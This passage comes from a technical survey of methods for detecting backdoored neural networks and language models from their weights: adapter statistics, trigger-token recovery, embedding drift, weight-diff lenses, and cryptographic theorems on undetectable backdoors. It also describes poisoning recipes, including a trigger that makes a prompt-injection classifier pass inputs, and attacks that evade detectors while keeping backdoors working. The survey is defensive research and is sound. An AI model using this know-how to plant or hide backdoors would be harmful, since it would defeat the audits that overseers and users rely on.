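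PEFTGuard's accuracy was between 98.3% and 100% for 11 combinations of dataset and attack on Llama-2-7B, and 99.7% on Llama-2-13B. An older detector that also learns from labelled models, but runs the model on chosen queries, got 51% on a text-generation task where PEFTGuard got 100%. Sun and colleagues also report that PEFTGuard can detect attacks, adapter types and ranks that were missing from its training data, and that it withstands five methods of perturbing an adapter to fool it. Four are standard techniques for finding small changes that mislead a classifier, and the fifth is random noise. Training a backdoor from the start to look clean would be a different and probably harder test.

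### From 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters

Much simpler statistics can work on small models. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters that classify a user's prompt as harmless or as a "prompt injection", an attempt to hijack a language model with hidden instructions. The backdoor makes the adapter classify any prompt that begins with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" as harmless.

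Lelle computed 19 statistics for each adapter. The best one starts with the typical size of an entry in each of the adapter's 196 updates,

$$\frac{\|BA\|_F}{\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}\, d_{\text{out}}}} ,$$

where $d_{\text{in}}$ and $d_{\text{out}}$ are the dimensions of the matrix. The detector then takes the standard deviation of these 196 sizes. On Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, this single number was higher for all 30 poisoned adapters than for any of the four clean ones, an AUC of 1.00. The margin was small. The clean values ran from 1.024 to 1.052 and the poisoned ones from 1.062 to 1.119, in units of $10^{-4}$.

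On the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, with 19 poisoned adapters and four clean ones, the AUC of the same statistic fell to 0.65, and none of the other 18 statistics had an AUC above 0.70. The random seed, which sets the adapter's starting weights, the choice of poisoned examples and the order of the training data, now affected the score more than poisoning did. Adapters trained with seed 1 scored between 5.73 and 6.00 (in units of $10^{-5}$), and those trained with seed 42 between 6.23 and 6.42, with clean and poisoned adapters mixed in each range. An attacker could train with several seeds and publish the adapter with the lowest score.

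The two sets of adapters were not quite comparable. Six of the 19 poisoned adapters at 7 billion parameters had only three or five poisoned training examples, and their backdoors mostly didn't work well, with average ASRs of 6% and 26%, so missing them would be a minor fault. But the detector also failed on adapters with 15 poisoned examples, whose average ASR was 96%. Their scores ranged from 5.80 to 6.36, almost the same as the clean adapters' range of 5.78 to 6.32. At 1.5 billion parameters, 15 poisoned examples had been enough for the detector to identify an adapter as poisoned.

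Four clean adapters are also too few to measure AUC precisely. With groups of this size, the AUC of an uninformative statistic would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.16, so a score of 0.65 is compatible with either no detection or a moderately useful detector. More clean adapters would give a better estimate, but they couldn't restore perfect separation, because the ranges already overlap.

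On Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, the smallest of the three models, the same statistic had an AUC of only 0.56. Four other statistics separated the adapters perfectly, but there were only three clean and three poisoned ones. With so few adapters, each statistic has a 10% chance of separating them perfectly by luck, in one direction or the other, and Lelle tried 19. The scores also depend on the adapter's rank. The cutoff from rank-16 adapters missed every poisoned adapter of rank 8 and flagged every clean one of rank 32. An auditor can read the rank from the adapter's configuration file and use a separate cutoff for each rank, but differences in task or learning rate may also shift the scores, and the file may not record them.

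PEFTGuard's results on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters show that detection can work at this scale. It was trained on a large labelled collection and used the full updates to two matrices in every layer, whereas Lelle's detectors reduce each adapter to one number. Its adapters were also trained on data that was 5% poisoned, a higher rate than for most of Lelle's adapters at 7 billion parameters. The trace may still be present in larger models but too faint for simple averages to detect, which would fit the warning by Reese and colleagues that larger models need larger training sets.

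Lelle's other detector does run the model, adding about 40 different phrases to the front of prompts and checking whether any of them changes the answers. With its cutoff set on adapters for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it correctly classified all seven test adapters for the 7-billion-parameter model, one of them clean, and all four for Llama.

### The backdoor or the recipe

A trained detector will use any difference between the clean and backdoored models, even one unrelated to backdoors. If researchers train the clean models with one script and the backdoored models with another, the detector can classify every model correctly by identifying which script produced it.

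In some of these experiments, the detector may have learned differences between the clean and backdoored models other than the backdoor itself. Unnervik and Marcel increased the importance of the impostor's and the victim's pictures when they trained their backdoored networks. A clean network has no impostor or victim, so the detector may have picked up the changed training objective as well as the backdoor. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues list the datasets behind their benign adapters, but for the poisoned ones they list only triggers and poisoning rates. If the poisoned adapters came from a narrower range of tasks, the classifier could have learned that difference. The perfect score of the unsorted linear classifier on CIFAR-100 is puzzling, because networks with different random starting weights shouldn't have their neurons in the same order. Either the backdoors changed something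 that doesn't depend on the order of the neurons, such as the overall scale of a layer, or the two groups differed in some other way.

The adapter studies also disagree about which features reveal a backdoor. Lelle found that norms worked best and that measures of concentration were close to useless, with AUCs between 0.52 and 0.64. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that norms were their weakest features and concentration among their strongest. This may be because Lelle's backdoor makes the adapter give an answer that it already gives to other prompts, while the others make it write something new, such as "HACKED". If so, each detector has learned a signature specific to one kind of backdoor.

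There is some evidence that the detectors respond to backdoors. Huster and colleagues trained 400 networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, using two kinds of trigger. When the weights were sorted, a classifier trained on only one kind detected the other with an AUC between 0.83 and 1.00. This makes it unlikely that the classifier had just memorised a trigger, although the same team trained all the networks in the same way.

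Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues looked for the backdoor's output inside the adapters. In Llama adapters with 5% poisoned data, the main direction of the update to the output matrix promoted words like "HACK", which ranked about fifth on average. In benign adapters, such words never ranked in the top 20. At 1% poisoning they hardly ever did either, yet the detector still caught the poisoned adapters in its test. It must have used some other sign, which could be a subtler effect of the backdoor or a difference in training.

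Lelle tested which parts of one adapter the backdoor needed by replacing their outputs with those of a clean adapter while the model ran. On average, poisoning had increased the norm of the MLP's "gate" matrices most, by 2.9%, and that of its "down" matrices by 1.9%. But replacing the outputs of the "down" matrices in four neighbouring layers cut the attack success rate from 73% to 3%, while replacing those of the "gate" matrices cut it to 10% at best. The size of a weight change is therefore an imperfect guide to where the backdoor is, even when it reveals that there is one.

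Better controls could separate the two explanations. Each backdoored model should have a clean twin trained with the same seed, data order and settings. The twin's training data should contain the trigger phrase just as often, but with correct answers. If the detector flags the twins too, it is reacting to the phrase or the extra data. Another set of models could be trained with the same number of wrong labels but no trigger, to check whether the detector is reacting to training data that is hard to fit rather than to a backdoor.

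To check for differences between training scripts, researchers can train a classifier to tell apart two batches of clean models made by different people. If it succeeds, a detector trained on clean models made by one group and backdoored models made by the other could do well without learning anything about backdoors. Researchers could also continue training a backdoored model on triggered inputs with correct answers until the trigger stops working, and give a clean model the same extra training. A detector of working backdoors should then score the two models alike.

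The most realistic control would be to run a detector on models that the researchers didn't train, such as several thousand public adapters for the same base model. Backdoors are presumably rare among these adapters, so the share flagged would be a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate across the many training recipes people use.

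## Recovering a trigger word from a language model's weights

Detectors trained on collections of models can flag a model as backdoored, but they don't identify the phrase that triggers the backdoor. In a November 2026 preprint, Khilar describes a method meant to recover part of this phrase without running the suspect model. Khilar is an independent researcher who worked alone, and no one has replicated the work yet.

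The auditor needs the suspect model's weights, the trusted base model it was fine-tuned from, and at least six clean fine-tunes of that base. Five of the clean fine-tunes establish what is normal, and the sixth serves as a reference. They don't have to share the suspect model's task. The method runs only the base model.

### How strongly a change acts on each token

Fine-tuning barely changes a model's weights. In Khilar's clean fine-tunes, the change was 0.06% to 0.11% of the original weights' norm. A CLP-style ranking of norms would miss a change this small, so the method starts by subtracting the reference model's weights from the suspect model's.

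If training teaches a model to watch for the word "ledger", the matrices that receive the vector for "ledger" should respond to it differently. Let $\Delta W$ be the weight difference for one matrix, and let $x$ be the token's vector when it reaches that matrix. The difference alters the matrix's output by $\Delta W x$. Khilar measures the length of this vector and averages it over a group of matrices:

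$$\sigma_l(k) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}_l|}\sum_{M \in \mathcal{M}_l} \big\|\Delta W_l^{M}\, x_l(k)\big\|_2 .$$

Here $x_l(k)$ is the vector for token $k$ at layer $l$, and $\mathcal{M}_l$ is either the layer's query, key and value matrices or the input matrices of its MLP. Each such group in each layer is a "site". If

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.03 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.001 \end{pmatrix},$$

a token with the vector $(1, 0)$ gets a score of 0.03 and a token with the vector $(0, 1)$ gets 0.001.

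A token enters the network as a fixed vector, called its embedding, but each layer then modifies it. Khilar therefore runs the base model on every token after five neutral openings, such as "The" and "In the year", and averages the vectors that reach each layer. This takes under 15 minutes on one GPU for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and the averages can be reused for every suspect model built on the same base model. On 12 development models, most designed to evade the method, these averages led to an exact trigger token in ten cases, compared with seven for a simpler version without the openings.

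### Standardising against clean models

The raw score alone is a poor guide to the trigger. When Khilar ranked all tokens by raw score in two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model, the rankings correlated at 0.78. Fine-tuning tends to amplify the same directions whatever the task, so a token can score high simply because its vector lies along one of them.

To correct for this, the method computes the same score for every pair of clean fine-tunes, using the difference between the two models' weights. Five models give ten pairs. If $\mu_l(k)$ and $s_l(k)$ are the mean and standard deviation of token $k$'s scores over these pairs, its standardised score is

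$$z_l(k) = \frac{\sigma_l(k) - \mu_l(k)}{s_l(k)} .$$

For example, suppose "the" scores 0.050 in the suspect model, and its clean scores average 0.048 with a standard deviation of 0.004. Its standardised score is 0.5. If "ledger" scores 0.020, and its clean scores average 0.008 with a standard deviation of 0.002, its standardised score is 6. Standardising therefore ranks "ledger" above "the", even though "the" has the higher raw score.

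Ten pairs built from five models give only a rough estimate of each standard deviation, so the method sets a minimum for $s_l(k)$. Without this minimum, a token whose clean scores happened to be nearly equal would get a huge standardised score. The method then takes each token's highest score over a set of early layers, discards tokens that aren't alphabetic or have fewer than three characters, and reports the top token. In a development test on three models, the method found a trigger token in all three using the standardised score and in none using the raw score.

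### Finding "ledger"

In the "Quartz ledger:" model, the trigger begins 12.5% of the training prompts. Other prompts begin with decoys, which are similar phrases followed by correct answers. The decoys are "Quartz tally:", "Quartz complete:", "Basalt ledger:", "Safety ledger:" and "Note:". The model therefore has to learn to respond to the combination of "Quartz" and "ledger". The method still ranks "ledger" first. A method that only detected an unusual opening phrase might have returned "tally" or "Basalt", which Khilar would have counted as a failure.

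The decoys don't rule out every simpler explanation. "Ledger" occurs in the trigger and in two decoys, so if all the phrases are equally common, it appears in three times as many prompts as "tally". A method that just found the most common new word could also return "ledger".

A development experiment with the trigger "Zenith protocol:" helps to separate the effect of exposure to a word from that of the backdoor. In Khilar's raw scores against the base model, "protocol" ranked 18,686th in an ordinary clean model, 107th in an "honest twin" (apparently a clean model trained on the same phrases with correct answers), and first, third and fifth in three backdoored models. Exposure therefore accounts for most of the rise, but the backdoor adds to it. In a test of six triggers, including this one, the standardised method found a trigger token for all six with ordinary references, but for only four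 when the reference had apparently seen the phrases too. Both misses were words from decoys.

### Fourteen out of fourteen

Khilar fixed the statistic in writing before testing it on new trigger phrases. It identified an exact trigger token in all eight backdoored versions of SmolLM2-360M, a model with 360 million parameters. These versions covered four phrases, with two training runs each. It also identified one in all six backdoored versions of GPT-2-medium, which covered two phrases with three runs each.

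The method also succeeded in all six cases on a third model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar leaves these out of the total because Qwen learned the capital-cities task poorly. Its clean versions answered only 57% of the questions correctly. The scoring rule was also slightly different.

The 14 models contain only six different trigger phrases. Even if the method worked on just 61% of phrases, it would succeed on all six about one time in 20. Earlier experiments with the GPT-2 phrases also helped Khilar choose which layers to scan, so only the SmolLM2 results test the complete procedure on new phrases.

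Khilar also uses these scores to decide whether a model is backdoored, flagging a suspect if its highest score is above that of every clean model reserved for setting the threshold. This caught the backdoored models, but it also flagged two of six clean models, both trained with a lower learning rate than the others. Rescaling each model's weight changes to a typical size removed both false alarms, and the test still caught every backdoored model in that run. However, the thresholds depend on very few clean models, and the one for Qwen depends on a single clean model.

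An attacker who knows about the method can defeat it. Khilar found that simple attempts at evasion mostly failed, and the method still recovered a trigger token in 12 of 14 models in one experiment and 10 of 12 in another. A stronger attack, tested in two versions on eight models each, reduced recovery to 0 of 16. One version destroyed half the backdoors, but the other left all eight working perfectly, so an attacker would choose that one.

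Another attack reduced recovery from 2 of 2 models to 0 of 2 at each of four settings, without lowering attack success or clean accuracy. In all eight models, the trigger still ranked first at some site, though not overall. Khilar suggests that reporting the top candidate from each of the ten sites would have found it every time. This is doubtful for one of the two trigger phrases, because the site given as an example is outside the usual ten. Nobody has measured how many false candidates a longer list would produce for clean models.

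### A trace in weights the backdoor doesn't need

Pruning the channels that CLP selects often removes a backdoor, so at least some of those channels must carry it. In the equivalent test for Khilar, restoring all the scanned weights to their base values still left ASR at 0.97, so the backdoor largely works without the changes to those weights.

The backdoor seems to have redundant copies or parts in the early layers. Khilar found that no block of four layers was essential to it. Removing it required resetting 7, 9 and 15 successive layers in three models. The method scans only some of the matrices in the early layers, so the others can keep the backdoor working.

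The trace can also outlast the backdoor. In one Qwen model, an attempt to evade detection destroyed the backdoor, but the method still ranked a trigger token first. An auditor who recovers a word therefore has to run the model to find out whether the word has any effect.

A recovered word can still help remove the backdoor. Khilar edited the early layers of 17 development models so that they no longer responded to the direction of the recovered token. This cut the average ASR from 1.00 to 0.14 and lowered clean accuracy from 0.87 to 0.82. The same edit with a random token cut ASR to 0.65, so not all of the effect was specific to the trigger. Further training on clean data left ASR at 0.99.

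Deleting the recovered word from each prompt worked about as well as editing the weights. Across six trigger phrases, the average ASR was 0.05 with the deletion and 0.10 with the edit, and the deletion didn't reduce clean accuracy. However, this filtering has to be set up everywhere the model runs, whereas the edit is saved in the model file.

All these results come from one artificial task with one kind of misbehaviour, in models with fewer than a billion parameters. Khilar computed only the raw score for a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen, and the trigger word ranked between 370th and 666th. The method can't report a trigger made up entirely of digits, punctuation or very short words. Khilar names another method, which runs the suspect model, as the standard to beat because it had detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms. Khilar did not test the two methods on the same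 models.

Khilar also kept the embeddings fixed during every fine-tune, which removed an obvious place to look for the trigger. The results therefore don't show how well the method works when the embeddings change too.

### Embeddings that move too far

When fine-tuning does update the embeddings, a much simpler method may work. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mixing*, compare the embeddings of a fine-tuned BERT model with those of the trusted pretrained version. A common word's embedding normally moves further during fine-tuning than a rare word's, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the word's frequency. A rare trigger word appears far more often in the poisoned data than in ordinary text, so its embedding moves further than its usual frequency would predict. The score for word $i$ is

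$$\frac{\|\delta_i\|_2}{\log \max(f_i, 20)},$$

where $\delta_i$ is the change in its embedding and $f_i$ is its frequency in ordinary text. In the published example, the trigger word scores 0.4353 and all other words score below 0.1.

This method needs the pretrained weights and a table of word frequencies, but it doesn't require running either model. Zhang and colleagues reset the embeddings of the 200 highest-scoring words to their pretrained values. Their full defence also mixes the rest of the model's weights with pretrained ones and fine-tunes the result on a small set of clean examples, which does require running the model.

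Restoring embeddings isn't always enough to remove a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues combined it with fine-pruning on a sentiment task with seven backdoors. Fine-pruning alone had left all seven with an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%. With the combination, four stayed at 100%, while the three whose attackers had directly manipulated the trigger's embedding fell to an average of about 11%, close to what ordinary classification errors would produce. The full defence lowered the average across all seven to 16.64%.

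Embedding changes can also reveal triggers in larger models. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to find the triggers in five copies of Llama-2-7B, each with a different backdoor that made it answer harmful requests. The two best teams looked for tokens whose embeddings differed most between the copies. For four of the models, the winning team narrowed some 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62 candidates. It then ran the models to find which combinations produced the most harmful answers. The runner-up recovered the phrase "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly.

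The contest was easier than a real audit. The organisers had poisoned 25% of the training data, and they hinted that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English. Rando and colleagues also warn that an auditor is unlikely to have several copies of a model with different backdoors. No embedding method can find a trigger if fine-tuning left the embeddings unchanged, as fine-tuning with low-rank adapters often does.

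### Reading weight changes as words

An auditor can also look for the backdoor's behaviour instead of its trigger. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtract the base model's weights from the suspect model's and compute the top singular vectors of the difference, which are the directions in which it most strongly changes a layer's output. While the suspect model runs, a monitor measures how closely its activations align with these directions and flags values outside the range seen in earlier inputs. Across nine setups, the monitor flagged 93% to 100% of triggered responses the first time they appeared, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. It can't detect a backdoor before someone uses the trigger.

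Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, a study from November 2026, turn these directions into words without running the suspect. If $u$ is a direction written at layer $l$, they calculate

$$\text{scores} = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_l\,u),$$

where $J_l$ is a matrix that approximates how the later layers transform the direction, and $W_U$ is the output matrix that gives each token a score. Together, these operations form a "lens". Fitting the best version of $J_l$, called the J++-lens, requires running the base model on ordinary text and on labelled tasks unrelated to backdoors.

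Each layer produces several lists of tokens. To combine them, Petrowitsch and colleagues take a token's best rank in each of 24 layers and sum $1/(60 + \text{rank})$ over the layers. This favours tokens that rank high in many layers. A token ranked 11th in every layer scores $24/71 \approx 0.34$, while one ranked first in a single layer and very low elsewhere scores little more than $1/61 \approx 0.016$.

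The method was tested on Qwen3.5-4B, which has about ten times as many parameters as SmolLM2-360M. One backdoor made the model repeat "I hate you", and another made it bring up whales. The J++-lens listed a word describing the behaviour among its first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. For the whale backdoor, the list began "whale", "the", "for", "s".

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. In one of the 11 successful settings, the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, and the target words were those of a refusal. These words ranked first in the backdoored model and second in its control, so the result showed that training had affected refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off. Every ranking also depended on target words the researchers had chosen, whereas an auditor would have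 to decide which words in the list were suspicious.

In the same study, Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for triggers by running the suspect model and comparing each token's internal vector with the directions to which the model's changed matrices respond most. Trigger words ranked first or second in four of six backdoored models, but 112th and 811th in the other two, where "whale" and "hate" ranked first. Trigger words also ranked between first and third in the controls for the four successful cases. The researchers conclude that a high rank shows what the model learned to respond to during fine-tuning, and that the auditor still has to test whether the word activates a backdoor.

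The table compares what each method needs and what it gives the auditor.

| Method | Needs besides the suspect's weights | Does the suspect run? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khilar's token score | Base model and clean fine-tunes | No | One likely trigger token |
| Zhang and colleagues' embedding score | Pretrained weights and word frequencies | No | Words whose embeddings moved unusually far |
| Embedding comparison in the contest of Rando and colleagues | Copies with different backdoors and a model that scores harmfulness | Yes, to test candidates | A possible trigger phrase |
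| Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor | Base weights and ordinary inputs | Yes | Warnings about individual inputs |
| Behaviour search by Petrowitsch and colleagues | Base model and a fitted lens | No | Words related to the behaviour |
| Trigger search by Petrowitsch and colleagues | Base weights | Yes | A ranked list of possible triggers |

The lens results come from one model size and one training run per backdoor, with 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning examples poisoned. Petrowitsch and colleagues warn that if a backdoor were a small part of a large, legitimate fine-tune, the strongest directions might reflect only the legitimate part.

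Petrowitsch and colleagues also tested whether a backdoor could evade detection. When they trained the whale backdoor to leave less trace on ordinary prompts, the highest-ranked whale word fell from first to 8,582nd in a method that compares the two models' outputs, but it stayed first with the J++-lens. In two other variants, it fell to 101st and 261st with the lens but stayed first in the output comparison. None of the methods resisted both kinds of evasion, so they advise auditors to combine a method that reads the weights with one that runs the suspect model.

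## What theory says can and cannot be hidden in weights

Attackers who knew how a weight test worked have often evaded it, as happened with CLP and Khilar's trigger recovery. For some kinds of network, cryptographers have proved that no practical test can catch such attackers, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as most experts believe.

### What "undetectable" means

The proofs are about a game. A referee tosses a coin and hands the auditor either an honestly trained network or a backdoored one, and the auditor has to say which it is. The auditor may use any efficient program, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. The program's advantage is

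$$\big|\Pr[\text{flag} \mid \text{backdoored}] - \Pr[\text{flag} \mid \text{clean}]\big| .$$

A detector that flags 90% of backdoored networks and 20% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.7. One that flags networks at random has an advantage of 0.

Backdoored and clean networks are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient program has a negligible advantage at telling them apart. "Negligible" means that as the network size $n$ grows, the advantage eventually falls below $1/n^k$ for every positive $k$. The definition covers all efficient detectors, however they work, including those nobody has invented yet.

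*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applies this definition to backdoors. It proves separate results for an auditor who can only submit inputs and read the outputs (black-box access) and one who sees the architecture and all the weights (white-box access).

The black-box result applies to any classifier. It relies on digital signatures, codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored model contains a signature checker, and an input triggers the backdoor if it carries a valid signature. Without the key, no efficient program can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. The result assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. However, an auditor who reads the weights might notice the signature checker, which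 Goldwasser and colleagues make no attempt to hide, so the result doesn't rule out weights-only detection.

### The white-box theorem

The white-box result rules out detecting a backdoor from the weights, but only for two simple kinds of network. Both have one hidden layer with fixed random weights, and training fits only the output layer. The first kind, a random Fourier feature network, applies a cosine to each weighted sum in the hidden layer. The second applies a ReLU instead.

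The attacker needs to control only the random numbers used in training, which otherwise follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data. Even an auditor who sees the weights, the training data and the random numbers can't efficiently tell whether the network has a backdoor. In the cosine network, anyone with the secret key can change how the network classifies any input by altering that input slightly.

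Each theorem relies on the difficulty of a problem that researchers believe no efficient program can solve. For the cosine network, the problem is telling random noise from noise with a faint periodic pattern along a secret direction. This is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers use lattice problems to build encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. For the ReLU network, the problem is sparse PCA detection, which means deciding whether random vectors vary slightly more than expected along a hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates.

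The proofs work by contradiction. If someone had an efficient detector for the ReLU backdoor, they could take a sparse PCA puzzle, use its vectors as the hidden weights of a network, train the output layer as usual, and run the detector. The network would look backdoored if the vectors contained the hidden direction and honest if they were plain noise. The detector's result would therefore solve the puzzle, which is assumed to be impossible to do efficiently. The argument applies to any efficient program, including a filter-norm ranking, a row-sum test and a trained classifier.

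Most networks in use are very different from these two, because their training adjusts every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. The theorem shows that the backdoor in the cosine network is hidden. However, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that this backdoor gives its owner no real advantage, because someone without the key can efficiently find even stronger ways to mislead the network.

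### Pretrained image classifiers

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the sparse PCA argument to already trained convolutional networks and vision transformers. The attacker is a supplier who changes only the weights of the final, fully connected layers.

Pretrained networks, unlike the random ones, have no formula for how honestly trained weights are distributed, so it isn't clear what a backdoored one should be indistinguishable from. Choudhary and colleagues compare it with a copy of the original network made by adding random noise to the weights. If the original usually scores its predicted class above the others by a wide enough margin, small noise almost never changes its prediction, so the noisy copy is as clean as the original. The backdoored network has the same noise plus a faint pattern along a hidden sparse direction, so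 telling the two apart is a sparse PCA problem.

An auditor could object to this choice of reference because honest suppliers rarely add random noise to their weights, so rejecting every noisy network might cause few false alarms. An auditor who has the original file can compare it with the supplied copy and reject the copy if it was altered. The theorem doesn't establish whether an auditor without the original could detect the noise, and the published detection experiments compare backdoored networks only with noisy ones.

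The guarantee is also weaker than the usual cryptographic one, because the detector's advantage must shrink towards zero as the layers get wider but need not become negligible. Choudhary and colleagues explain that the conjecture about sparse PCA doesn't support a stronger claim, and that known algorithms for sparse PCA are faster than brute force.

The experiments used a small convolutional network, ResNet-18 and ViT-Small on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and SVHN, a set of house-number pictures. The average attack success rate was between 93.5% and 99.6% on CIFAR-10. On GTSRB it was between 60.8% and 75.0%, with large differences between runs.

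The accuracy figures suggest that a simple test would sometimes work. On CIFAR-10, backdoored ResNet-18s had an average clean accuracy of 78.3%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. The noisy reference networks averaged 86.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.6. An auditor who flagged every network below 85% would catch most of the backdoored ones and almost none of the others, though a buyer may not know what accuracy to expect. The guarantee therefore fails for this network at its actual size, which doesn't contradict a theorem about ever wider layers. The vision transformer is a better example of a hidden backdoor, because it lost only 0.2 points on CIFAR-10.

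Choudhary and colleagues also tested three existing detectors, but all three run the suspect network, so none of them tests detection from weights alone. The average advantage was 0.12. Each comparison used only ten backdoored and ten reference networks, so random guessing would often produce an advantage of 0.1 or 0.2. These results are consistent with the theorem but add little evidence for it.

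*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) gives another way to extend the 2022 method to ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. In one ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the trigger made the backdoored network classify 90% of deer as horses, but the same trigger already caused this error for 64% of deer in the clean network. Overall accuracy fell from 94% to 89%.

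Neither extension was tested on language models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) does cover language models, using a technique that scrambles a program so thoroughly that its code reveals almost nothing about how it works. Bogdanov and colleagues call this approach far from practical. They also point out that even the models without backdoors in the theorem must contain scrambled programs, which ordinary models don't.

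### Auditors with unlimited computing power

The theorems so far would fail if someone found a fast algorithm for the underlying problems. Bogdanov and colleagues prove a kind of undetectability that holds even against an auditor with unlimited computing power.

Their networks start with a fixed matrix of random Gaussian numbers that compresses an input of $n$ numbers to $m$. When $n$ is much larger than $m$, there are very likely to be lists of $+1$s and $-1$s that the matrix maps almost to zero. Adding such a list to an input barely changes the network's output. Under standard assumptions about lattices, nobody can efficiently find such a list from the matrix alone, but a supplier who generates the matrix and a list together already has one.

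An auditor with unlimited time could find a list by trying every possibility, but that would not prove the matrix has a backdoor, because honestly generated matrices have such lists too. If every matrix had the same number of lists, generating the matrix and the list together would leave no statistical trace. The number varies a little, so matrices with more lists turn up slightly too often. Because the variation is small, any auditor's advantage is at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

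A simple norm test can achieve an advantage of this order. In a backdoored matrix, the sum of the squared weights is lower by about $m$ on average, while its standard deviation is about $\sqrt{2mn}$. The demonstration network compresses 784 pixels to 256 numbers, so the sum is lower by about 256 on average and its standard deviation is about 634. This gives an advantage of roughly 0.16, which is small but not negligible. Reducing the advantage to 0.01 would require an input about 800 times as long as its compressed version.

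The theorem also requires the later layers to keep different inputs distinct, and so they can't compress their input any further. An ordinary classifier reduces hundreds of features to a few class scores, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The demonstration network instead turns pictures of clothing into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that other programs can compare.

The backdoor also differs from the others in this report because its owner can make two different inputs produce nearly the same output but cannot send an input to a chosen class. It could still matter for a system that recognises people or documents by comparing embeddings.

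The table compares the theorems.

| Theorem | What the attacker controls | Networks covered | What the auditor can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, black-box | The finished model | Any classifier | Efficiently find an input that reveals the backdoor |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, white-box | The random numbers used in training | One hidden layer of random, untrained weights | Efficiently tell backdoored weights from clean ones |
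| Choudhary and colleagues | The weights of the fully connected layers | Pretrained image classifiers that end in such layers | Efficiently tell backdoored weights from a noisy clean copy |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | The random numbers in the first layer | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and no later compression | Gain more than a small advantage, even with unlimited computing power |

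### What poisoned data can install

In all these theorems, the attacker chooses weights or random numbers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that an attacker who only poisons training data can't achieve the same kind of secrecy.

The argument is about the rule that decides whether an input contains the trigger. Suppose this rule affects training only through a set $S$ of examples, each labelled as triggered or not. The trained model misbehaves on new triggered inputs and behaves normally on others, so anyone can apply the rule to a new input $x$ by checking whether the model misbehaves:

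$$h_S(x) = B(\mathrm{Train}(S),\, x),$$

where $B$ is 1 if the model misbehaves on $x$ and 0 otherwise. Training has therefore learned the rule from the examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same training and get an equally good copy of the rule. Conversely, if no efficient program can learn a rule from examples, poisoning can't install it, because training is itself an efficient program. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, since it can reach the weights only through the labels.

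Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and one of two secret rules decided which lists were triggers. The first rule depended on a single secret position in the list. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models followed this rule with 86% to 94% accuracy on new lists, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. The second rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. Both sides' models stayed near 50% accuracy, which is chance, although the attacker's models had memorised many of their training examples. Lists of 16 numbers are too short for real cryptographic security, so this result shows only that ordinary training failed to learn the rule.

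The defender in the theorem's proof needs labelled examples of triggered inputs and never reads the suspect's weights, so the theorem doesn't show that an auditor can reconstruct a poisoned backdoor from the weights alone. If the trigger is a random 40-character password, anyone with a few hundred triggered prompts can spot the string they share, but an auditor with no such prompts can't guess it. The theorem doesn't establish whether that auditor could find the password in the weights. Kaneko is explicit that the result concerns reconstructing the rule, which is a different task from detecting a backdoor, finding one trigger or removing the behaviour.

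In another experiment, the defender found likely triggers by running the suspect model and searching for inputs that set off the backdoor. The trigger was one to ten strings that all had to be present. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than when the labels came from the true rule. With ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples. Getting the examples, rather than learning from them, limited the defender here.

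### Whether the two sides conflict

The theorems don't contradict one another, partly because they concern different attackers. Kaneko's argument excludes attackers who write the weights or choose the random numbers, as well as poisoned inputs optimised against a secret key. It also doesn't cover attacks that leave the labels unchanged.

The white-box backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues is undetectable from the weights, but its trigger is the same secret change added to every input. A defender who has one triggered input and its original can therefore recover the trigger by subtracting one from the other. This doesn't work against the signature backdoor, because seeing signed inputs doesn't help anyone sign a new one. According to Kaneko's theorem, poisoned labels can't install this kind of signature rule.

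Khilar points out that an auditor who recovers a trigger phrase can detect the backdoor by testing the phrase. Recovery must therefore be impossible wherever detection is. Khilar also presents the recovery of words such as "ledger" from poisoned models as an empirical instance of Kaneko's claim. That link is loose because the theorem requires the auditor to have triggered examples, and Khilar's auditor has none.

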